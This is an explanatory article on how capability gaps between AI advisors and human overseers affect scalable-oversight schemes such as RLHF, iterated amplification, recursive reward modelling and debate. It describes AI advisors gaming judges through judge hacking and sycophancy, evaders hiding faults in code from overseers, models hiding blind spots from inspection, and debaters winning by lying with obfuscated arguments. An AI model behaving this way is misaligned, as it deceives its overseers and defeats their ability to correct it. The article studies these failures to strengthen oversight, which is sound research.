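# How capability gaps between AI advisors and human principals affect oversight schemes

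## Advisors, principals and what a capability gap is

Many schemes for overseeing artificial intelligence have a person rely on an AI system for answers, arguments or criticism. The system may know less than the person, slightly more or far more, and this difference is called a capability gap. Capability gaps are part of the problem of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Researchers disagree about how large the gap can be before an oversight scheme stops working. Some want to give the overseer enough AI help to surpass the system it oversees, and others expect a weak judge to manage if two strong systems argue against each other. Other proposals involve consulting systems only slightly stronger than the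 overseer, or relying on a strong system to learn more than its weak supervisor could teach it. Sceptics would not use advice that nobody can check.

For example, on October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known fundamental forces. Such a proof would settle the first half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Five outside physicists agreed to check the proof. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, which the physicists said they “do not claim to fully understand”, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. It came with about a million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

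The committee relied on a computer to check that the formal proof was valid, and itself checked whether the theorem in the code was the one OpenAI had announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hard question for a problem like this one. To answer it, the committee compared the definitions and problem statements in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Even with a machine-checked proof, experts still disagreed about what the model had achieved. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post from the day after the committee released the code, argues that the official statement of the prize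 problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, such as a mass gap.

Someone without a committee can put the question to another AI system. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results in an earlier OpenAI release. ChatGPT called it “a serious hallucination”. This left two conflicting claims from two AI systems, and a person still had to choose between them.

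The principal is the person, or the trusted system standing in for a person, whose goals count and who decides whether to act on advice. The advisor is the AI system that supplies answers, arguments, proofs or criticism, and the principal does not assume that it is trustworthy. An overseer is a person, a weaker model, or a person with AI help that evaluates or rewards a system's output. A judge is an overseer who picks an answer after advisors present arguments. A protocol is the fixed set of rules for what an advisor may say and what the principal may do with it. The physicists were both principal and overseer, and their protocol included a computer check of the code and their own tests of the theorem.

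### Why human approval stops being enough

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and training shifts the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. The method therefore optimises for approval, which rises with quality as long as the evaluators can tell good work from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when evaluators cannot make that distinction, RLHF produces models that merely sound truthful. They see an early form of this in sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to repeat users' opinions back to them.

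Suppose a rater compares a sound proof with a flawed one that reads just as well. If the rater prefers the sound proof 90 times in 100, training pushes the model towards sound proofs, with some noise. At 50 in 100, the ratings contain no information about soundness, and the model learns from whatever else sways the rater, perhaps a confident tone. Below 50, training rewards the flaw. Collecting more ratings does not fix this, because averaging removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. An advisor that wins approval by exploiting these systematic errors is judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for the main danger to oversight by biased judges.

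### Kinds of gap

A capability gap is how much better the advisor is than the principal at the task in hand, and it is negative when the advisor is the weaker of the two. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives a formal version for a judge with two consultants. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns each party a capability κ, a number from zero upwards, and assumes an increasing function f that turns capability into accuracy:

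accuracy = f(κ)

A party's accuracy, κ, is the probability that it answers a question correctly on its own. The weak asymmetry assumption is that the judge's κ is lower than the better consultant's, and the strong assumption is that it is lower than both consultants'. Using one number per party makes theorems easier to prove, but ability has several parts, and an advisor can be better than its principal at some and worse at others.

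Knowledge is the easiest part of a capability gap to measure. Carro and colleagues asked people without special training to choose between a true and a false statement about matters such as quantum computers and black-hole images. They chose correctly about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Language models chose correctly about 80% of the time when the researchers had not first instructed them to hold a particular belief.

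An advisor can know more than a person without being better at reasoning. Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant and a set of specialised exam questions. They expected the assistant to know more of the relevant facts than the participants but be worse at putting them together. A participant could therefore still contribute by spotting an answer that did not follow.

A difference in speed can create a capability gap between an advisor and a principal of equal skill. In another of their tasks, Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The participants could have answered unaided with more time, but the limit made them rely on the model. Research mathematics now has a similar problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's release of October 2026 held 722 manuscripts on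 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic that calls the release industrial pollution, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that so many papers will exhaust the human attention that mathematics needs to sort good results from bad. Their point about attention holds even if a specialist could check any single paper, because nobody can check them all as fast as a model writes them.

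Persuasive skill also varies independently of knowledge. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue about a story that it could read and the judge could not, they suspected that it was worse than human debaters at arguing and deceiving. The reverse is more worrying for oversight, because an advisor that knows somewhat more than its principal but is much more persuasive can convince the principal of claims well beyond what the evidence supports.

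An information gap, which arises when experimenters hide a text or a tool from the principal, differs from a gap in ability because communication can close it. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, each round of argument could reveal up to 1.8% of the story on average, and they noted that an unlimited debate could reveal all of it and remove the judge's disadvantage. They deducted points from the judge's score for each extra round, so that the judge had to decide with limited time and attention. Sharing information does not close a gap in reasoning, which the Yang–Mills committee still faced even though it had all 1,147 pages.

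The size of a gap, and even its sign, depends on the principal. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, one of the five participants scored far higher alone than the other four, with 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the timed stories. Both also beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded them from the analysis because the assistant was not a stronger advisor for them.

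Mathematics in late 2026 shows how uneven AI systems' lead over people is. The systems now outdo almost everyone at finding research-level proofs. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that one of the October proofs would have earned a human author an “instant Fields Medal”, the field's most famous award. But the systems are much worse at writing proofs that people can follow. A senior mathematician told Information Age that, as a journal editor, he would have binned one of the papers as unintelligible.

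They also make errors that readers must catch. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and authors have retracted three of the others over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and reports that nobody has yet run them systematically for many of these papers. A valid formal proof can also differ from the text beside it. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of another prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. AI systems may also struggle with proofs that need wholly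 new ideas. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, guesses that its unsolved half will take much longer because the model would find no earlier work to build on, according to the article in Mint.

### What experiments use in place of a real gap

Ideally, an experiment would have people oversee a system that surpasses every expert, but nobody could reliably grade the result. Bowman and colleagues therefore built on a design by the researcher Ajeya Cotra known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the specialists only grade the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using a test's known answers in place of specialists, and by letting participants chat with the model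 but not retrain it. Sandwiching preserves the participants' uncertainty, but it cannot reproduce errors that no living expert would recognise, because someone more capable than the model has to find the errors.

Researchers often use weaker language models in place of human judges because they cost less and work faster. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to language models across nine tasks, which would be hard to match with people. They also varied the kind of gap. On some tasks they hid an article from the judge, and on others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge and advisors saw the same question. But a weak model is an imperfect substitute for a person. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging an argument between others is an unfamiliar task for models because developers tune them mainly to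 answer questions directly. The correct answer may also have been in a model's training data. Carro and colleagues add that their strongest judge models were close in ability to the advisor, so a disappointing result could mean that the gap was too small to test anything.

Lay participants bring back human habits of judgement, including prejudices that an advisor might exploit. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions from such people, with the model Claude Opus 4.5 as advisor. Their questions were simple in structure and difficult only because the subject was unfamiliar, so nobody had to follow a long derivation or trace a fault through a large program. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having specialists verify them. By contrast, hiding a text from the judge lets experimenters control exactly what the judge is missing, but Kenton and colleagues object that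 superhuman systems will probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge too.

The advisors in these experiments are also stand-ins. They mislead because a prompt tells them which side to argue, whereas the theory of debate concerns systems that training has already pushed towards whatever wins. Without such a prompt, current models mostly tell the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a judge who simply believed a strong model would therefore score very well today without overseeing anything. It proposes measuring the agent score difference instead, which is the score an advisor earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one. If a judge ends up 80% confident in the true answer after hearing the case for it, and 80% confident in the false answer after hearing the case for that, the difference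 is zero and the advisor has no incentive to be honest.

### Elo ratings

To compare gaps of different sizes, some researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess, a score for skill from which one can calculate the chance that one player beats another. With the difference taken as the stronger side's rating minus the weaker side's, the weaker side's chance is:

win chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

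When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and each side has a 50% chance of winning. A side that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten, so at 800 points behind it wins about once in a hundred games. The base of ten and the divisor of 400 are chess conventions.

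*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to games between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. In one game, the evading model hides a fault in a computer program and the overseer must notice it. The researchers play every overseer against every evader, record how often each one wins, and fit the ratings that best reproduce those records. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an evader, because it may be better at one role than the other. The researchers use the same framework to model a chain of oversight, in which each trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one.

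A rating for one game also differs from a rating for general ability. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a player has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once more ability brings no benefit, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. If each extra point of general ability on the rising stretch adds only half a point of skill for both sides, a lead of 400 general points shrinks to 200 in the game, and the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 9% to 24%. General ability is also hard to measure. For a simple counting game, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and they caution that those scores may partly reflect what people like.

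### Consultancy, debate, amplification and distillation

In consultancy, a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge questions it before choosing. Experimenters usually assign the advisor the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in everyday use, too, a person questions one model and then decides whether to accept what it says.

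In debate, two equally capable advisors argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a looser version, in which a critic comments on a proposed answer and acts more as a verifier than as an advocate.

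Amplification makes the overseer more capable by letting it split a hard question into easier ones, pass those to AI assistants and combine their answers. Someone checking a thousand-page proof might ask one assistant whether a lemma holds and another whether the next step uses it correctly. The assistants could split their own questions in the same way.

A person working with assistants in this way is slow. Distillation trains one model to directly produce the answers that the person and assistants would reach together. That model can then serve as the assistant in another round of amplification. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* lists this cycle as iterated distillation and amplification.

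## The view that the overseer must stay ahead of the system it trains

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, compares the system in training with an overseer made up of a person and all of that person's AI assistants. A model may be far better than the unaided person at a task and still be worse than the person working with twenty copies of that model. As long as the model is worse than this team, the team can oversee the next version.

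Suppose a person answers 50% of a set of hard questions correctly, one copy of an AI assistant answers 70%, and the person working with several copies of it answers 75%. The assistant is 20 points ahead of the person but 5 points behind the team. Developers can use the team's answers to train a successor, which might reach 74%. If the person and several copies of the successor then reach 79%, the new team is ahead of the successor too.

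Christiano expects small steps like these to be possible because neural networks are normally trained through many small adjustments, so their ability rises gradually. He argues that before anyone builds an aligned system (one that acts as its users intend) with an IQ of 200, they can build an aligned system with an IQ of 199 and have it help. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, in which the first, weak system is aligned and each step preserves alignment. He agrees with his critics that people who faced an arbitrarily powerful system without such help would lose.

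### Iterated distillation and amplification

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, another writer's summary of Christiano's scheme, starts from a trade-off. Developers can train a system to copy what people do, which keeps its behaviour within a familiar range but limits its ability. Or they can reward it for results, which lets it discover better methods but also ways to score well that nobody wanted. The scheme is meant to exceed human ability while using only the safer kind of training.

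The summary's example is a personal assistant. A person, H, first trains a model, A[0], to write emails and arrange meetings as H would. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it works faster and H can run many copies. In the amplification step, H asks one copy to find a time for a client's team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, then combines the results. This team is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than H or A[0] alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new model, A[1], to reproduce the team's decisions quickly. H then works with copies of A[1], and the stronger team trains A[2]:

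A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

H is the same person in every round, so the overseer becomes stronger only because the assistants do. Distillation restores speed, which matters to Christiano because he thinks a safe method that made AI systems even ten times slower would almost certainly fail, since less careful competitors would overtake it.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure used those suggestions to explore many continuations and choose a better move. The network then learned to predict the search's choice. The rules of Go determine who won, but no outside score shows whether a team of assistants is improving at an open-ended job. The goal exists only in how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

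The summary lists three conditions as probably necessary for the scheme, but not as sufficient. Distillation must produce a faster model without losing anything its overseer values, and amplification must combine aligned assistants without making the combined system misaligned. The third condition, which is very strong, is that at least some people, given enough time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants, could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

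*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates how a realistic question might be split, using a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The person asks assistants to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. An assistant working on costs can pass on separate questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. Someone must then weigh costs now against costs in thirty years. This is partly a value judgement, and the model is supposed to learn such judgements from how the person makes them.

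The split can be inefficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy alone, their answers are still useful for training. The copies can also work one after another, so a task may be suitable even if people could not divide it among colleagues working at the same time. Problems whose central idea is too complicated for any single worker are harder. Christiano's example is a textbook on general relativity written by a team whose members each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. Every sentence would have to be correct even though the understanding was spread across the team.

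### The 2018 experiment and later work

Christiano and his co-authors tested the full cycle at OpenAI on five puzzles with known answers. In one, a model saw a permutation, a fixed way of rearranging up to 64 items, and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 repetitions. Another asked for the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links. A short computer program took the person's place and split up the questions. To find where an item lands after 20 rearrangements, for instance, it asked where the item lands after 10, then asked the same question again from the new position:

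σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

At first the model answered at random, so its replies were useless to the program. But the program could work out two or three rearrangements without help, and the model learned to copy those answers. The program could then combine the answers to handle larger numbers of rearrangements, and the model learned those too. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, so they rarely had to consult the program.

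The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. Direct training took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the researchers consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, but needed somewhat more training and about twice the computation per question. If a person's time is the scarce resource, amplification saves a lot of it.

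Christiano and colleagues also found the negative gap on which Christiano's view depends, since the model was always less accurate than the team training it. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at a given level of difficulty than the model was on questions one level easier, because the team needed several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own.

The puzzles were much easier than real questions would be, because the program always split them correctly and got the right answer whenever it asked for a single basic fact. The researchers wrote that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

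In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from people. The non-profit Ought set out to gather evidence on whether amplification preserves alignment and whether people can keep extending their abilities with it. Bowman and colleagues ran experiments that gave people a chat assistant, which resembles one round of amplification. They did not train a new model on the results, so they could not test whether gains continue over many rounds. Much of the interest has since moved to debate. LessWrong's index of posts on scalable oversight, with entries up to October 2026, lists six posts with "debate" in the title and one, from December 2024, about amplified oversight.

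### Recursive reward modelling

The second main version of this view trains agents with reward instead of copying. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the kind of training used in RLHF and applies it repeatedly. A user trains a first agent, A₁, without help. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A₂, which helps evaluate A₃, and so on. An assisting agent might summarise a large amount of data, solve a smaller problem for the user or interpret what is happening inside the agent being trained.

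For example, a user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read all of every draft to score it. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so the user can train the assistants first. Similarly, if an agent writes research papers, a reviewer agent could check whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately.

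The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of time with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. An agent that proposes x for a user to check is like a claim that some x exists with a certain property. Adding an assistant gives a more complicated claim:

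there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y) holds

Here x could be a plan, y an objection, and φ the user's finding that the plan survives the objection. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every", which suggests that a chain of agents could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy holds only if the assistant finds the most damaging objection, and training does not guarantee that it will.

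Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anyone can answer a yes-or-no question by guessing, but checking the answer may require solving the whole problem. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. The Yang–Mills proof only partly supports this, because the physicists still had to work out whether the code proved the right theorem.

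The user must also decide what to evaluate. If the assistants judge a novel's plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks whether it copies another book, training does not discourage plagiarism. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent may arbitrarily change any aspect that the evaluation omits. They propose that one agent list what to evaluate and another look for omissions. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the work and relies more on agents from earlier rounds. The team may therefore stay ahead of the agent it trains while the user understands less and less of the detail.

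### How errors add up in a tree

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next. A simple calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose a person splits a question into three parts, assistants split each part into three again, and this continues until there are four levels below the original question. The resulting tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes, and someone has to give an answer at each. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any error spoils the whole, the chance of a correct final answer is:

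0.99¹²¹ ≈ 0.30

Majority voting recovers most of the lost accuracy. If three assistants answer at every node, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The whole tree is then right about 96% of the time, but it requires 363 answers instead of 121. One more level of splitting would increase the tree from 121 nodes to 364.

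| Answers at each node | Error at each node | Whole right, 121 nodes | Whole right, 364 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 30% | 3% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 96% | 90% |
| Majority of three, half of errors shared | 0.5% | 54% | 16% |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 1% | 30% | 3% |

In the table, "half-shared errors" means a 0.5% chance at each node that all three assistants make the same mistake, plus a 0.5% chance that each makes a mistake independently. Even this partial overlap removes most of the benefit of voting, and if all errors are shared, voting doesn't help at all. Errors normally overlap between copies of one model, because the copies have the same training and are likely to give the same wrong answer.

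*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a personal research note, reports that a project called MAKER used voting to get language models through more than a million steps without an error. MAKER had strict automatic checks, but the note argues that weaker checks can also work if they accept correct answers more often than wrong ones and do not all fail in the same places.

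Errors may do less damage in real trees than the calculation implies, because a wrong answer to one part does not always make the final result wrong. A small mistake about maintenance costs might not change which transport design is better. The person or program combining the answers may also notice a mistake. In the 2018 shortest-route puzzle, the program checked whether a proposed first step was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it was not. But voting on the parts will not help if the person split the top-level question badly. Engels and colleagues later modelled chains of oversight with success rates derived from Elo ratings instead of a fixed error rate.

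Voting is harder on open-ended questions because two good answers may differ. Christiano suggests letting three agents discuss a decision, propose an action each and vote on the proposals. If each agent has a 1% chance of working against the user, two of the three would do so together only about three times in 10,000. But he notes that the agents must be able to recognise good proposals from one another and must be similar in ability. A hostile agent much cleverer than the other two could undermine the team's oversight by influencing which of their proposals won, or by leading them into mistakes too subtle for them to foresee.

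### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a system made of well-intentioned parts would itself be well-intentioned. If kind and honest people each perform one small step of a huge computation that none of them understands, he argues, their kindness doesn't affect the outcome, because they can't tell whether the computation will help or harm anyone. He imagines a relay of workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it, and asks how they could invent an advanced technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He thinks they would either never succeed or end up blindly operating a larger intelligence, with no more control over its aims than a dog trained to press its buttons.

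Christiano replies that he does not assume aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thinks systems become misaligned through particular pressures in the way developers optimise them. His plan is to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He accepts that a team of aligned agents could still carry out a misaligned search for solutions, in which case the scheme would not have helped. He thinks the disagreement is mainly about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on specific tasks. The 2018 puzzles do not settle it, because the program that split the questions already contained a correct, if slow, method for answering them.

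Yudkowsky also worries about flaws in imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and he regards this as the most interesting idea in the scheme. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program would need more skill to play Go just like a particular master than to beat him. If developers settle for an inexact copy, it would probably be safe if it were slightly less intelligent than the original and otherwise identical. However, if the standard is only that people can't tell the copy from the original, it might have any flaw that people can't detect, and later rounds would train new models on teams of copies like this.

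Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is unrealistic and does not rely on it. He wants imperfect copies to fail by being less competent, without acquiring aims of their own. For this he relies on two further lines of research: letting a smarter overseer see the model's internal reasoning, and finding the situations where a model is most likely to behave badly. He says he would largely give up hope for his approach if either proved impossible.

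A related objection challenges the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run it to confirm that it works, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send hidden radio signals. Christiano again answers that the overseer should be smarter than the system that wrote the program, with enough access to that system's reasoning to see what each part of the program is for. A team that had fallen behind the system could not rely on this solution.

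The two also disagree about where the process can start. Yudkowsky thinks a learner able to imitate people closely would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano says the first assistant can be less capable than a person and similar to the AI of the time. AI systems have become far more capable since that exchange, so a developer beginning now would need to start from a weak model or find another reason to trust a strong one.

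### When training overshoots the overseer

Whether a system stays behind its overseer depends partly on how developers train it. In the 2018 puzzles, the model was trained only to copy the team's answers, so it was not rewarded for surpassing them. But the same paper expects that in many important uses, developers would turn the team's judgements into a reward and train the model to maximise it, as recursive reward modelling does. That training does not stop when the model reaches the team's level, and once the model is ahead, the training can reward judge hacking. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers the copying version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asks for them to be given different names.

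Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which researchers stopped updating a model that predicted people's scores and trained a new agent against it. The predicted score kept rising while the agent's real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting new feedback throughout training, so that users can correct such exploits as they appear. This works only while the user, with whatever help is available, can still recognise an exploit.

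Copying does not fully rule out overshooting either. If Yudkowsky is right that close imitation takes more ability than the original has, a model might reproduce the team's answers exactly while being capable of more than it shows. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which, as an extra safeguard, a person inspects the model whenever training changes it, using that same model for help. The help is always up to date, but it comes from the model under inspection, which may have the same blind spots or a reason to hide them. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, raises a similar difficulty for recursive reward modelling. Even with accurate feedback, preventing deception would require tools for looking inside both the agent and the model that rewards it. Another proposal draws on amplification but adds an advisor slightly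 stronger than the principal, so there is a small positive gap from the start.

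## The view that a weak judge can oversee strong advisors who argue against each other

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a judge could get the truth from two far stronger advisors by having them argue against each other, as long as the advisors were about equally strong and only one could win. They assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an advisor that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training both advisors to win will make both honest.

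In the basic game, both debaters answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge rewards whichever debater said the most useful true thing. If someone asks where to go on holiday, for example, one debater might answer Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the third statement would have wrongly chosen Alaska, so the debate continues until one debater has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

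This exchange leaves out most of what anyone could say about Alaska and Bali. All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. The path is informative if both debaters are strong, because either would have taken a better branch if there had been one. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot evaluate a professional's move can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score at the end.

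Irving and his co-authors came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. In the simplest form of amplification, a person, or a model imitating a person, chooses which smaller questions to ask. In debate, an opponent trying to win chooses them, so the method can work even when no person could think of the right question.

### What the complexity result proves

In their theoretical case for debate, Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and ask which problems the judge can settle with different amounts of help.

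Without help, the judge can settle only problems that it can solve itself, the class P. With one prover, it can also settle problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them. If a second debater can object to the first one's answer, the judge can settle claims of the form "there is an answer x such that, for every objection y, x survives", as in recursive reward modelling. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

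| Who takes part | What the judge checks | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question itself | P | Whether a number is prime |
| Judge and one prover | A proposed solution | NP | A very large sudoku |
| Judge and two debaters | The last point in dispute | PSPACE | Who wins at Go with a limit on moves |

A debate about the number of primes below a million shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose one debater claims there are 78,500, when there are actually 78,498. The debater must then give a count for each half of the range, and because the two counts have to add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first debater splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime.

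A single prover can achieve more than the table suggests if the judge may ask random questions over many rounds. A 1992 result shows that one prover can then convince the judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this theorem needs a precise mathematical definition of a correct answer, so it fails when correctness depends on a black box that can be consulted but not inspected, such as a person's judgement. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again in such cases, which is a strong reason to use two advisors for questions about what people want.

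The PSPACE result is about which strategies exist, but developers also need training to find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, although it calls it tempting to conclude that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Irving and colleagues suggest that training could fail if both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start winning by lying again.

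### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper included one experiment, which used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debates, two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could lie about a pixel. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

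These figures come from games in which the liar had to name its false digit at the start. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a loss for honesty if any worked. Accuracy was lower, at 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, when the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one.

The honest side also benefited from moving second. In the four-pixel game without commitment, it won 68.4% of the time when it did so and 51.0% when it moved first. The debaters used the same search procedure, so this difference came from the rules alone. They also had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, which brought them close to perfect play. The experiment therefore did not show whether trained debaters would do as well. The judge's only disadvantage was that it could not see the image. Later experiments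 with written arguments had mixed results, which depended partly on whether the judge lacked information or ability.

### Why the debaters have to be evenly matched

In the PSPACE result, the debaters can be exponentially more powerful than the judge. A gap between the two debaters is more dangerous. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to tell lies the other cannot refute.

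Suppose a judge recognises every flaw that a debater points out, but the weaker debater can find the flaws in only 30% of the stronger one's lies. The stronger debater then wins 70% of the time when it lies. A cleverer judge would help only if it could find flaws by itself, and such a judge would have little need for the debate. If the weaker debater finds the flaws in 95% of the lies instead, lying succeeds only 5% of the time, even if both debaters are far more capable than the judge.

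Developers can match the debaters in ability by using two copies of one model. They can also let each copy read the other's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. Irving and colleagues think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, although the opponent might still be unable to refute them. But copies are likely to share blind spots, so both may miss the same flaw.

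The judge must still meet some minimum standard. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater claims that a particular lemma contains the first mistake, and the two narrow their disagreement to one small inference. The judge can check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. They expect this example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. Lean now checks proofs written as code, as in the Yang–Mills case. Debate is more relevant to questions Lean cannot settle, such as whether the theorem in the code is the one OpenAI announced.

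### Obfuscated arguments

Even when two debaters are equally able, one may have a harder task. Suppose one offers a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. Its opponent knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but only one step is wrong and neither debater can tell which. The argument divides into ten blocks of 100 steps, each block into ten groups of ten, and each group into single steps. At each level the opponent must say which part contains the mistake, and it can only guess. On average it finds the false step in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge sees a sound step and rewards the dishonest debater.

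If the judge instead rejected long arguments even when nobody had found a flaw in them, honest debaters with long, sound arguments would lose as well.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them.

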